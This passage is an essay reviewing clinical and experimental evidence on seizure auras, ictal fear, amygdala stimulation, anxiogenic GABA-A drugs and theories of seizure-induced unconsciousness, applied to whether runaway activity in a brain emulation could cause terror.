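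People can also feel an aura when the EEG shows no change. *Significance of simple partial seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy* (1996) examined 183 patients who reported an aura during monitoring, and the EEG changed in only 51 of them. *Prognostic significance of independent auras in temporal lobe seizures* (1989) used electrodes deep in the temporal lobe and found changes with at least some auras in most patients. People can therefore feel a discharge too small or deep for scalp electrodes to detect, even though they can fail to notice one large enough to show up clearly. A monitor that measured only an emulation's total activity would be a poor guide to what the emulation felt.

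There is some doubt about whether subclinical seizures have no effect on experience. *Under-sampling in epilepsy* points out that the patient may not have noticed the seizure, or may have forgotten it, and recommends the more cautious term "electrographic seizure". An effect can also be too subtle to notice without testing. Lankhuijzen and colleagues cite evidence that some of these seizures briefly impair thinking.

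### The seizures nobody describes

Everything known about auras comes from people who could remember and describe them. Ye and colleagues left out patients with intellectual disabilities who could not describe their symptoms, and those who had seizures only in their sleep. *Auras and experiential responses arising in the temporal lobe* notes that patients can report auras because they remember them, unlike many of the larger seizures that follow.

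This favours seizures that stay small. Some patients have several different auras in a row as a seizure moves from one brain area to another. Researchers quoted in Patient Care's *Multiple aura seizures signal surgical candidates* suggest that these patients can recall the whole sequence because the seizure does not reach deeper structures or the other side of the brain. If the same seizure had spread further, the person might have felt just as much at the start but remembered none of it.

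Auras may therefore be a better guide to what an emulation might feel when one area becomes unstable than when activity runs away everywhere at once. If activity in an emulation ran away as fast as it did in the macaque model, there might be almost no time for the kind of experience patients describe.

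## When does a seizure bring terror?

Fear is the emotion patients most often report from focal seizures. Neurologists call it ictal fear when the discharge itself causes it. Even then, the person may start looking for a reason to be afraid within seconds. Of all the symptoms of epilepsy, fear gives the most reason to worry about what runaway firing would feel like to an emulation.

### Ictal fear, dread and panic attacks

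People with epilepsy have good reason to fear seizures, so researchers have to separate ictal fear from dread of an oncoming seizure. Cao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value*, counted fear only if it came on suddenly at the start of a seizure, had no context, and was not fear of the seizure itself. Biraben, Taussig and colleagues (2001), in *Fear as the main feature of epileptic seizures*, chose eight patients, leaving out people who were merely afraid of having a seizure. They also left out people who were clearly unconscious during their seizures, since someone can look terrified without feeling anything.

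The difference between the fear a seizure causes and the dread of that fear is probably less clear to the patient. Someone whose seizures have begun with fear for years will learn to dread that feeling, and the dread may come almost as soon as the fear does.

Ictal fear also resembles a panic attack closely enough to mislead doctors. *Ictal Fear or Panic Attack, This Is the Question* (Castellana, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2024) describes a 25-year-old woman whose doctors had misdiagnosed her seizures as panic attacks for 15 years. Since the age of eight, she had had episodes of sudden fear, palpitations and nausea that lasted about a minute. An antidepressant had not helped. When doctors at a research hospital filmed her and recorded her EEG, she had five episodes, all with intense fear. During one, she phoned her father for help. In another, she saw people in the room watching her and telling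 her to breathe. She kept bringing her right hand to her mouth, and she often chewed. Yet she could talk, and in one episode she followed simple commands.

The EEG showed abnormal rhythmic activity over her right temporal lobe, and a scan showed a probable malformation in her right amygdala. Between seizures she did not seem anxious. She scored 0.2 on a questionnaire's anxiety scale, where 1.5 would have been cause for concern, and zero on its scale for phobias.

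Castellana and colleagues list several differences that help doctors tell ictal fear from panic disorder. Ictal fear lasts half a minute to two minutes, while a panic attack lasts five to ten. Automatic movements such as chewing are common in ictal fear, and some patients hallucinate or have déjà vu. People with panic disorder often worry about the next attack and avoid places where it might happen, but people with ictal fear usually don't. But a patient can have both conditions, and people with epilepsy have panic attacks about six times as often as other people.

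Ictal fear is usually brief because focal seizures are. Chung, Reed and colleagues describe a 44-year-old woman who had a prolonged panic attack during a focal seizure that did not stop (*initial involvement of the posterior orbital gyrus in prolonged panic attack associated*). Her case suggests that fear can continue for as long as the discharge does. In an emulation, a similar state might last until someone intervened.

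### How common is it?

Cao and colleagues reported fear auras in 31 (21%) of their 146 surgical patients. They cite other estimates ranging from 7% in people with focal epilepsy of unknown cause to 36% in people with scarring in the inner temporal lobe. Castellana and colleagues put the figure at 10% to 15% for temporal lobe epilepsy in general. *Behavioral Seizure in a Patient With a Cavernous Malformation Finding in CT* cites a rate of 5% to 10% for all focal seizures.

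These are percentages of patients, not seizures. Cao and colleagues included anyone who had felt fear in at least one seizure, so the chance that a given seizure was frightening was lower than 21%. Their patients also had epilepsy that drugs could not control. Most people with focal epilepsy, then, do not feel fear as part of their seizures, even though the neurons involved fire in ways that do not occur in a healthy brain.

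### Where the fear comes from

Successful operations give some evidence about where fear auras start. In 24 of the patients with fear auras, surgery ended both the seizures and the auras. The surgeons operated on the temporal lobe in 15 of them, the frontal lobe in seven, and more than one lobe in two. Surgery worked equally well for 15 people with parietal, occipital or insular epilepsy, none of whom had fear auras. Fear was more common in frontal lobe epilepsy (7 of 14 patients) than in temporal lobe epilepsy (15 of 69), but the numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

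Removing the tissue where a seizure starts also stops the seizure from spreading, so surgery can't show which tissue produces the fear. Electrodes inside the brain are better for this. *The role of the limbic system in experiential phenomena of temporal lobe epilepsy* (Gloor, Olivier and colleagues, 1982) reports that 18 of 29 patients had emotions, memories or perceptions of the kind Penfield described, either during their own seizures or when doctors stimulated the brain. Researchers using such electrodes in the 1970s and 1980s noted when a stimulus set off a widespread after-discharge, which Penfield had not always done. They found that activity in the amygdala almost always caused some emotion, most often fear.

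In a more recent study, doctors stimulated points in the temporal lobes of 74 patients a total of 938 times before deciding about surgery. Only 79 of the stimulations (8.4%) caused an emotion. It was fear in 67 cases, happiness or pleasure in nine and sadness in three. No patient reported anger or disgust. The amygdala was the most sensitive site, but only 12% of stimulations there caused an emotion, compared with 3% on the outer surface of the lobe. Stimulation at 50 pulses per second caused emotions twice as often as stimulation at one pulse per second. Women felt fear in 16% of stimulations and men in 3%, a difference nobody has explained.

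Stimulation was less likely to cause emotion in patients with a scarred hippocampus, which suggests that the current produces fear by driving healthy circuits to do roughly what they normally do. A seizure that starts in a scarred hippocampus can spread to an amygdala that still works, which may explain why people with scarring have a high rate of fear auras. By the same reasoning, a careful copy of the fear circuits in an emulation could make runaway activity more frightening than a crude copy would.

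Fear may come more easily from the right side of the brain. *Intracranial stimulation study of lateralization of affect* (2006) reports 23 emotional responses to stimulation, of which 21 were unpleasant, including fear and a sense of dying. Of the unpleasant responses, 18 came from the right side and three from the left. Discover Magazine describes a woman for whom stimulation of the right amygdala was "doom and gloom, very scary", while stimulation of the left gave her "a good feeling". But Cao and colleagues found fear auras in 24% of patients with right-sided seizures and 19% of those with left-sided seizures, a difference that was not significant. Seizures spread, so one that begins on one side may frighten the person only once it reaches the other.

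The amygdala is one part of a larger network. Biraben and colleagues argued that ictal fear involves the inner temporal lobe and two frontal regions, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes and the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. *Characteristics and Neural Correlates of Emotional Behavior during Prefrontal Seizures* (2022) supports this with 469 seizures from 42 patients. Thirty-three patients felt or showed emotion during seizures, much more often negative than positive. The researchers distinguished "passive fear", which went with activity in the amygdala and nearby structures, from an "active threat response", which went with activity in the anterior cingulate and other frontal areas. The back of the orbitofrontal cortex was active in both.

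Seizure activity farther from the amygdala can also cause fear. *Ictal Fear during parietal seizures* (2023) describes a patient whose fear coincided with activity in the left parietal lobe and the upper temporal lobe, while the amygdala was not involved. In another patient, fear began one second after a change in the left occipital lobe and 12 seconds before the discharge reached the amygdala. Electrodes record only nearby tissue, so undetected activity elsewhere might explain a single case. But Castellana and colleagues cite two more in which electrodes seemed to rule out spread from the parietal lobe to the inner temporal lobe.

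### Stimulating the amygdala without causing fear

Activity in the amygdala does not seem to be enough to cause fear. In *Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience*, Inman, Bijanki and colleagues (2020) stimulated the amygdala in nine patients who already had electrodes in place. They raised the voltage in steps from 1 to 12 volts and included sham trials without any current. The patients did not know which trials were shams. As the voltage rose, the patients sweated more and their hearts slowed, but they rarely felt any emotion.

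One man was an exception. Emory Health Sciences, a blog from the researchers' university, quotes him as saying that the stimulation was terrifying and "like I was about to get attacked by a dog". His heart sped up, unlike the others'. He added, unprompted, that it was fun, and explained that he could recognize the bodily feelings of fear while knowing there was no threat.

His remark offers little comfort, because he was in a hospital with researchers who could turn off the current. The woman with the malformed amygdala had had such episodes since childhood and had every reason to expect the fear to pass in a minute, but she still called for help.

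Another of the nine patients felt something only when the researchers stimulated both sides of the brain. This person smelled "burnt peppermint" and, at higher voltages, used words such as "weird" and "joy".

Weak currents don't explain why fear was so rare. According to Emory Health Sciences, 12 volts would have produced about 12 to 15 milliamperes, whereas the doctors who stimulated the 74 patients used at most 3. The electrodes and methods differed, so the comparison is rough. Inman and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have missed slight or brief emotions, but a patient would be unlikely to leave out terror.

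The two sets of results differ mainly in emphasis. In the larger group, too, about seven out of eight stimulations of the amygdala had no emotional effect. When stimulation does produce an emotion, fear is the most likely one.

The electrode's position may matter, because the amygdala has several subdivisions. *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports that stimulating them on either side of the brain caused both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The neuroscientist Eric Halgren argued that the response depends less on the electrode's location than on the patient's personality and concerns. If he is right, the same discharge could frighten one emulated person and not another, and we could not predict which from a map of the brain's "fear areas".

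Seizures that start near the amygdala also vary in how they feel. *Epilepsy and amygdalar enlargement*, a review of patients with an unusually large amygdala, lists intense fear among their symptoms, but also heat, dizziness, euphoria and a sense of wellbeing.

### Panic without an amygdala

A few people have lost both amygdalae to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic disorder. The best known is a woman called SM. A University of Iowa press release, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), reports that she had not felt terror since adolescence, and that snakes, spiders, horror films, haunted houses and a robber with a knife did not frighten her.

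In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked SM and two other women with the same damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. This gas makes people feel they are suffocating and can cause a short burst of panic. All three women panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the feeling as panic and said it was completely new to them.

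All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy volunteers did. If the damage made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked is 6/15 × 5/14 × 4/13, or about 4%. The researchers suggest that a working amygdala may normally hold panic back. Three patients are limited evidence for that, but even one patient's report, if accurate, shows that a person can panic without an amygdala.

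The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, raises the question of whether these women felt what other people call fear. SM had not felt terror for decades, so she might have used the word for a different feeling, such as air hunger. But she talks about fear appropriately in conversation and recognizes it in others. Her attempts to escape are also consistent with fear.

Before the test, many of the healthy volunteers sweated and their hearts sped up, while the three patients were calm. The amygdala therefore seems to matter more for fear of something outside the body, or about to happen, than for alarm that starts inside the body. The University of Iowa researchers suggest that this internal alarm may come from the brainstem, the insula and the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus.

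In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues retested two of the women, identical twins, with isoproterenol, a drug that resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain. After 4 micrograms, both felt anxious, but only one panicked. She rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, while her sister, who had nearly the same brain damage, felt none. Four of 15 healthy women panicked on the same dose. The twins did not know which injection they were getting, and salt water made neither of them anxious.

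The difference between the twins suggests that what a person senses in her body affects whether anxiety becomes panic. Most existing brain simulations have no lungs or heart to sense. A bodiless emulation could still panic, because a discharge could activate the areas that normally receive signals from the body, much as the man with the brain tumour felt pain in an unharmed arm.

### Why fearful behaviour and felt fear can separate

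A healthy person who meets a dangerous dog notices the threat, sweats, backs away and feels afraid, all within a moment or two. Different circuits contribute to each of these responses, and a seizure or an electrode can activate some of them without the others. Most of the patients tested by Inman and colleagues had bodily responses without feeling afraid. The patient SM felt fear despite lacking a functioning amygdala, which many textbooks treat as the source of fear.

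Experiments on healthy people suggest the same thing. Frightened people blink harder at a sudden noise, and the amygdala and nearby regions help to strengthen this reflex. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* concludes that people who breathe carbon dioxide can feel anxious and have a strong bodily reaction without such defensive behaviour. *Ictal Affect*, a much earlier psychiatric paper on seizures, similarly observes that a patient's emotion and bodily changes sometimes differ in character, and rejects the idea that the emotion is built on the bodily changes.

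Scientists disagree about which circuits produce the feeling. Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats helped make the amygdala famous, has argued that it contributes little to felt emotion in humans. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Edmund Rolls agrees and proposes the orbitofrontal cortex instead. He points out that damage there changes people's emotional experience much more than amygdala damage does. His proposal fits the prefrontal seizures well, since the orbitofrontal cortex was active in both kinds of fearful behaviour. It fits the parietal and occipital cases less well, unless the electrodes missed activity that reached the orbitofrontal cortex.

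This dispute makes it hard to monitor an emulation for terror. Intense firing in a simulated amygdala would be a reason for concern, but stimulating a real amygdala usually causes no fear. A quiet amygdala would not rule out fear either. If the emulation had a simulated body, its heart could race or it could try to flee without feeling any fear, as might happen in the unconscious patients whom Biraben and colleagues excluded.

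### Does weakening inhibition everywhere cause fear?

The seizures and electrodes described so far affected particular parts of the brain, but a badly tuned emulation might have too little inhibition throughout. Two drugs have had a similar effect in people. Both act on GABA-A receptors, the chloride channels through which the transmitter GABA inhibits neurons. Pentylenetetrazol blocks these receptors, and FG 7142 makes them respond less to GABA.

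The Hungarian psychiatrist Ladislas Meduna introduced convulsive therapy in 1934 because he believed seizures could relieve schizophrenia. Doctors injected pentylenetetrazol, sold as Cardiazol in Europe and Metrazol in the United States, and the wait for the convulsion became notorious. *In the shadow of the “psychopharmacological revolution”*, a history of a psychiatric clinic in Vienna in the 1950s and 1960s, reports that doctors there usually gave Cardiazol only to patients already in an insulin coma, to spare them the "agonising sensations" that came before the convulsion.

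The patients' own feelings are harder to determine. The word "agonising" came from a doctor and could mean terror, pain or something else. *How electroconvulsive therapy works in the treatment of depression* describes the chemical treatment as fear-inducing and often slow to act, with life-threatening side effects, and says that patients came to reject it. Patients could have feared such a treatment even if the drug itself did not cause fear. Many were also severely ill already, and some had been through the procedure before and knew what to expect.

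Electroconvulsive therapy is a rough comparison. The shock normally causes unconsciousness at once, so patients have no time to feel the seizure approaching. Patients still feared the early form of this treatment, so some of the fear of Metrazol was probably fear of the treatment itself. That fear can't easily explain the sensations that doctors in Vienna used a coma to prevent, because those occurred specifically between the injection and the convulsion.

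Even these sensations may not have come directly from weaker inhibition in the brain. Doctors had used Cardiazol to stimulate the heart and breathing before anyone used it to cause convulsions, and the twins' reactions to isoproterenol show that bodily sensations alone can make a person anxious.

FG 7142 is better evidence, because people who took it could feel anxious without having a convulsion. It is a beta-carboline that acts at the same site on the GABA-A receptor as benzodiazepines such as Valium, but has the opposite effect. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition, calm people and suppress seizures. *β-Carboline (FG-7142) modulates fear but not anxiety-like behaviour in zebrafish* describes FG 7142 as promoting both seizures and anxiety. According to *The Oscillatory Profile Induced by the Anxiogenic Drug FG-7142 in the Amygdala–Hippocampal Network*, researchers stopped testing such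 a drug on humans because people given it had severe anxiety and panic-like reactions.

Stopping was right, but it means that the human evidence rests on a few early experiments that nobody can repeat. Volunteers who take an unfamiliar drug in a laboratory may be nervous anyway. Mice, rats, cats and monkeys also behave anxiously on FG 7142, and they presumably have no expectations about it, though their behaviour can't confirm that they feel anxious. Neither drug weakens all inhibition equally. FG 7142 affects some forms of the GABA-A receptor more than others, and these forms are unevenly distributed in the brain, so it may cause anxiety mainly by disinhibiting the fear circuits.

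Venault and Chapouthier (2007), in *From the Behavioral Pharmacology of Beta-Carbolines to Seizures, Anxiety, and Memory*, report that beta-carbolines improve learning at low doses, cause anxiety at moderate doses and cause convulsions at high doses. They suggest that the GABA-A receptor may link the three effects. Mice bred to be sensitive or resistant to a convulsive dose also differed in anxiety and learning, which partly supports the idea. But some of the results went in the opposite direction, so the relationship is probably not a single scale from calm to anxious to convulsing.

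### Which runaways could be frightening?

Terror seems to require both activity in particular circuits and a brain that can still have experiences. The first condition explains why most focal seizures and most electrical stimulation cause no fear. The second explains why the doctors in Vienna could expect a coma to spare their patients the sensations before a convulsion. It also explains why a seizure that begins with fear may stop being frightening when it spreads and the person loses consciousness.

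By this standard, some of the simulations that have run away are poor candidates for terror, even if we assume they can feel something. The macaque model has no amygdala, brainstem or hypothalamus, and it ran away in about a tenth of the time that fear took to follow the occipital discharge. A complete emulation would have all the relevant circuits, and a runaway that began in or near them and spread slowly could meet both conditions for a minute or more.

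Beta-carbolines suggest that an emulation might feel terror without runaway activity. In Brunel's network, lowering the relative strength of inhibition from 5 to 4.5 halves the net inhibition, from 5 mV to 2.5 mV at 10 spikes per second, but the network stays on the stable side of the balance point. That network could not be anxious, but in a whole-brain emulation, a similar error in inhibition might resemble a moderate dose of FG 7142 that never wears off. The emulation's builders would see ordinary-looking firing rates and no seizure, so they might leave it running.

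## Why do generalized seizures abolish consciousness?

A brain can feel terror only if it can still have experiences, and many seizures seem to remove that ability. People usually don't respond to anything during a tonic-clonic seizure, and they don't remember it afterwards. Focal seizures in the temporal lobe can have a similar effect, as can absence seizures, for a few seconds and without convulsions. If runaway firing affected an emulation in the same way, its experience might stop soon after the firing began. To judge how likely that is, we need to know why people lose consciousness, and the reason seems to differ between kinds of seizure. Most researchers judge consciousness by whether patients respond, so their results are only indirect evidence about experience.

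### Three kinds of seizure compared

*Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness* (Juan, Górska and colleagues, 2023) compared 129 focal seizures that impaired consciousness with 50 that spread and became tonic-clonic. The 41 patients had electrodes inside their skulls, and most of the seizures began in a temporal lobe.

The focal seizures often left some abilities intact. Patients failed to answer questions in 80% of the seizures in which someone tested them, but in 54% they still interacted with the examiner in some way. The impairment worsened with time, and the share of patients who did not realize they were having a seizure rose from 73% in the first half of these seizures to 97% in the second.

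Even before the convulsion began, patients failed to follow commands to move in 93% of the seizures that became tonic-clonic, compared with 54% in the first half of the focal seizures. Once the convulsion began, nobody responded. Recovery is also slower. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Seizure types* describes a recovery period of minutes to hours after a seizure that usually lasts no more than three minutes.

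| | Temporal lobe seizure that impairs consciousness | Absence seizure | Tonic-clonic seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual length** | One to two minutes | Several seconds | About two minutes, including any focal stage |
| **Responses** | Often partly preserved | Anything from none to normal | None during the convulsion |
| **Activity in most of the cortex** | Slow waves, somewhat like deep sleep | Rhythmic spikes and waves, three or four per second | Intense fast activity mixed with slow waves |
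| **Recovery** | Impairment can outlast the seizure | Almost immediate | Minutes to hours |

### The network inhibition hypothesis

Temporal lobe seizures long puzzled neurologists. Englot and Blumenfeld (2009), in *Consciousness and epilepsy*, point out that disturbing the inner temporal lobe should cause memory loss, but that this doesn't explain why people so often become profoundly unresponsive. The seizure may involve only a small part of the cortex, and the rest should be able to keep working.

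Hal Blumenfeld, a neurologist at Yale, proposed with his colleagues that the seizure affects the rest of the cortex indirectly. They call this the network inhibition hypothesis, and it has five steps:

1. A seizure begins in the hippocampus or another part of the limbic system, a group of structures involved in memory and emotion.
2. It spreads to deeper regions whose neurons inhibit other neurons. One of these regions is the lateral septum.
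3. The seizure excites these inhibitory neurons, which suppress the arousal system, the deep circuits that keep the cortex awake.
4. The cortex receives less stimulation from the arousal system, including less acetylcholine, a chemical that helps maintain wakefulness.
5. The frontal and parietal cortex falls into slow waves of one or two per second, and the person stops responding.

A seizure can therefore cause intense firing in one place and depress activity in much of the rest of the brain. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* (2025), a rodent study from Blumenfeld's laboratory, suggests that the seizure may also cut off excitation that the arousal system normally receives, so blocking the inhibition alone might not be enough to wake the cortex.

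The best evidence in people concerns the slow waves. *Ictal neocortical slowing in temporal lobe epilepsy* examined 31 seizures in 11 patients. Fast seizure activity appeared in the temporal lobe where the seizure began, while large, irregular slow waves appeared in both frontal lobes and in the parietal lobe on the same side. None of the 11 patients had a seizure for at least a year after surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the seizures had started there.

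Unlike that study, *Impaired consciousness in temporal lobe seizures* (Englot, Yang and colleagues, 2010) compared seizures that impaired consciousness with seizures that spared it. It covered 63 seizures in 26 patients, and blinded reviewers judged from video whether each patient responded normally. The slow waves in the frontal and parietal cortex were significantly stronger when responses were impaired. They also tended to be stronger when the fast activity in the temporal lobes was stronger, as the hypothesis predicts.

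However, seizures that impaired consciousness were also more likely to have spread to both temporal lobes, and this spread could be the real cause. Englot and colleagues reply that other disorders of both temporal lobes do not impair consciousness. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because damaged tissue may just become inactive, while tissue in a seizure sends abnormal signals elsewhere.

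Recordings from the thalamus give some support to the earlier steps. *Cessation of gamma activity in the dorsomedial nucleus* (2015) found bursts of fast activity in one part of the thalamus while patients were awake. These bursts disappeared during focal seizures that impaired consciousness.

The comparison with deep sleep is only rough. Lundstrom, Boly and colleagues (2019), in *Slowing less than 1 Hz is decreased near the seizure onset zone*, found that slow activity after a seizure came with a rise in power across a broad range of frequencies, unlike slow activity in sleep. People woken from deep sleep also sometimes report dreams, so slow waves alone don't prove that experience has stopped.

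### Testing the hypothesis in rodents

In rodents, researchers can record the arousal neurons directly. *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* (2025) reports that neurons that release acetylcholine fire less during seizures that impair consciousness. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* (2024) reports that acetylcholine signaling also falls in the cortex, at the other end of the pathway. Slow waves accompanied missed responses, and the animals still responded during some seizures.

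This makes the link between a limbic seizure and a poorly aroused cortex fairly convincing, at least in mice. What the mice experienced is less clear. A mouse that misses a cue for a reward might be unconscious, but it might also be confused or unable to move properly.

### Can stimulation restore consciousness?

A stronger test would be to wake the cortex while the seizure continued. Researchers have tried this in rats by stimulating the thalamus and by activating arousal neurons with light. Yale University's clinical trial, *Stimulation of the Thalamus for Arousal Restoral in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy (START)*, has since extended this approach to people.

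The trial targets the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus that helps arouse the cortex. An early conference abstract on the trial describes a device that first stimulates the hippocampus to try to stop the seizure. If that fails, it stimulates the thalamus on both sides to try to restore consciousness. A special watch tests the patient's memory and responses.

According to a later abstract on the same trial, surgeons implanted the device in five patients. The researchers adjusted the current while the patients were awake, then tested whether it could rouse them from slow-wave sleep. A randomized, double-blind phase followed to test the device during seizures. Yale University now lists the trial as completed.

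If a patient began responding while the hippocampus was still seizing, this would be strong evidence that loss of arousal had caused the unresponsiveness. If the patient stayed unresponsive, the result would be harder to interpret, because the electrode might be slightly out of place or the current too weak. With five patients, it would also be hard to know how widely any result applied.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the relationship between seizures and the arousal system involves more than a temporary loss of input. *Nucleus basalis functional connectivity aberrations in temporal lobe epilepsy* examines an extended version of the hypothesis, in which repeated seizures disrupt arousal networks even between seizures. It reports that some of the abnormal connections improved after successful surgery, so the abnormality is more likely to have been caused by the seizures than present from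 birth.

The other study, *Thalamocortical seizure onset patterns in drug-resistant focal epilepsy*, recorded from 13 patients and found seizure discharges in the thalamus during 89% of their seizures. In 56% of those, activity in the thalamus and cortex was synchronous. So the thalamus often takes part in the seizure itself, and thalamic stimulation might have to overcome this abnormal activity as well as make up for lost arousal.

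### Absence seizures

Absence seizures are useful for studying consciousness because a child can have many of them in a day, and their effects can vary. In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 children and adolescents aged 6 to 19 as they watched letters appear once a second. They pressed a button for every letter in the easier task and only for an X in the harder one.

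During seizures, correct responses fell on average from 83% to 58% on the easier task and from 84% to 36% on the harder one. But in most seizures, participants either got nearly everything right or missed nearly everything. Guo and colleagues counted 139 seizures in which participants answered more than 75% of targets correctly and 160 in which they answered fewer than 25% correctly.

The spared and impaired seizures involved the same large networks on brain scans, including the thalamus and much of the cortex, but the changes were stronger when performance was impaired. On EEG, the power of the slow part of the discharge over the front of the head was about 50 times its normal level in impaired seizures and 25 times in spared ones. Impaired seizures also lasted longer, averaging 7.9 seconds compared with 3.8. However, the extra length can't be the whole explanation, because the EEG already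 differed when the seizures began, and the scans differed about ten seconds before that.

The main weakness is that Guo and colleagues mostly compared seizures rather than people, so someone who contributed many seizures could have a large effect on the result. Eleven participants had both spared and impaired seizures during scanning. Their seizures differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

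Neurons can fire less during a seizure even when the EEG shows large waves. In *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023) recorded individual neurons in a strain of rat that has absence seizures. Overall firing in the cortex and thalamus fell during seizures, although the pattern varied between neurons. According to Neuroscience News' *The Neuronal Basis of Impaired Consciousness in Absence Epilepsy*, the researchers also tested whether the rats responded to a sound and kept licking for a sweet reward, and scanned their brains during seizures.

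The cortex also keeps receiving information. *Persistence of Cortical Sensory Processing during Absence Seizures* presents evidence from people and rats that it still processes sensory signals. *Interruption of rat absence seizures by auditory stimulation* (2025) notes that during a seizure, children can sometimes continue a task they had already started and respond selectively to stimulation. A person who seems completely absent may therefore still be processing sights and sounds, though this doesn't establish whether they experience them.

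### When the cortex is too active

Low arousal does not easily explain why people lose consciousness in tonic-clonic seizures. Juan and colleagues measured the ratio of fast "beta" waves to slow "delta" waves, which falls during sleep. In focal seizures, the ratio decreased in areas beyond where the seizure began, but in tonic-clonic seizures it increased throughout the brain. Delta waves also increased in tonic-clonic seizures, especially towards the end, but the cortex as a whole looked more active than in sleep.

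In two other patients, the researchers also measured firing during three tonic-clonic seizures, using tiny electrodes more than two centimetres from where each seizure began. Before the convulsion, average firing rose in one seizure and fell in the other two. Once the convulsion started, firing was 83% to 235% above normal in all three.

Even the largest of these increases would only raise neurons' firing rates from 3 spikes per second to about 10. Neurons in the core of the seizure may have fired much faster, but large parts of the cortex can evidently take part in a seizure that abolishes consciousness while their neurons fire far below their maximum rate. An emulation might therefore lose consciousness long before its neurons reached that maximum.

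Some frontal lobe seizures fit the same pattern without a convulsion. In a 2025 study summarized by Chen, a neurologist at Weill Cornell Medical College, Salardini and colleagues compared 24 frontal lobe seizures that spared consciousness, 27 that impaired it, and 14 that became tonic-clonic. Where the seizure began, EEG power rose by similar amounts whether consciousness was spared (41%) or impaired (53%). Elsewhere, it rose by 11% when consciousness was spared and 40% when it was impaired. In tonic-clonic seizures, it rose by 637%.

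*Impaired consciousness in frontal lobe seizures*, a conference abstract, found no significant difference in duration between seizures that impaired consciousness and those that spared it. It concludes that frontal lobe seizures impair consciousness by spreading abnormal activity through the brain, rather than by reducing arousal.

The macaque model has no arousal system for runaway firing to suppress. If the model had experiences at all, runaway firing could still end them by disrupting the cortex directly.

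### Too much synchrony

Other researchers emphasize how activity in different regions is coordinated. In *Impaired consciousness during temporal lobe seizures* (2009), Arthuis, Valton and colleagues linked loss of consciousness to increased synchrony between distant parts of the brain, including the cortex and the thalamus.

They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialized systems at once. If you consciously see a dog, for example, you can name it, remember it, and decide whether to cross the road. According to the theory, these systems share information through coordinated activity across the cortex, especially in frontal and parietal regions.

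More coordination can make it harder for brain regions to share information, because useful coordination is selective. Some groups of neurons fire together while others do not, and the combination changes as a person's thoughts change. When a seizure forces distant regions into the same rhythm, they are strongly connected but have almost no new information to exchange.

Bartolomei and Naccache (2011) explain in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy* that the theory predicts consciousness will fail suddenly once coherence between brain regions passes some level, rather than fade in proportion to the coherence. *An ESR Framework for the Study of Consciousness* describes seizures as a way to find the minimum and maximum synchrony that consciousness allows.

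Researchers measure this synchrony by how well the signal in one region predicts the signal in another. *Altered synchrony and loss of consciousness during frontal lobe seizures* used this method on five regions during 52 seizures in 24 patients. But two regions can look synchronized because both follow a third. Slow waves that sweep through the cortex when arousal fails might also make distant signals more alike. The excess synchrony could then partly result from the network inhibition that Blumenfeld proposed, rather than being an alternative explanation.

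*Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* links impaired consciousness during focal seizures to a loss of complexity in brain signals. This finding fits the global workspace account but does little to favour it over network inhibition, because slow waves are also less complex than normal waking activity.

### Too few distinguishable states

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives another reason why uniform activity might end experience. The theory requires a conscious system to be differentiated, meaning that it can be in many distinct states. The system must also be integrated, so that its parts affect one another and the whole is more than a collection of separate pieces.

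A small calculation shows how a seizure could reduce differentiation. Imagine 100 neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent during a given hundredth of a second. If each fires with probability $p$, independently of the others, the variety of possible patterns, measured in bits, is

$$H = -100\,[\,p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,]$$

When $p$ is 0.5, this gives 100 bits, which corresponds to $2^{100}$ equally likely patterns. When $p$ is 0.99, as it might be in a network close to saturation, it gives about 8 bits. If all 100 neurons fire or stay silent together, only two patterns are possible, which gives at most 1 bit. So extreme firing and extreme synchrony both leave the network with little variety.

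This covers only half of the theory, which also requires integration. Neurons that fire independently have plenty of variety but no integration, and the theory's measure depends on cause and effect within the system rather than on the number of patterns. Applying the theory to an emulation also means setting aside Tononi's view that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious.

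The 2013 review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* suggests that excessive synchrony in seizures might prevent the cortex from producing differentiated activity. The most direct test would be to stimulate the brain during a seizure and see whether it always gave the same simple response. Nobody had published such data at the time of the review.

### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts can be partly compatible. Network inhibition explains how a small seizure depresses a large area of cortex, while global workspace theory and integrated information theory try to explain why a cortex in that condition has no experience. They disagree about which part of the cortex matters most and what would restore consciousness.

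Global workspace theory gives the frontal cortex a major role in consciousness, while many supporters of integrated information theory expect regions further back to matter more. *Neural Signatures of Unresponsiveness vs Unconsciousness During Epileptic Seizures* (Gorska, Kozma and colleagues, 2022) tested this using patients' reports of their experiences, collected within half an hour of a seizure. Slow waves increased in the frontal lobes of patients who had become unresponsive, whether or not they reported having been conscious. Slow waves in the temporal and parietal lobes increased only in those who seemed to have been unconscious.

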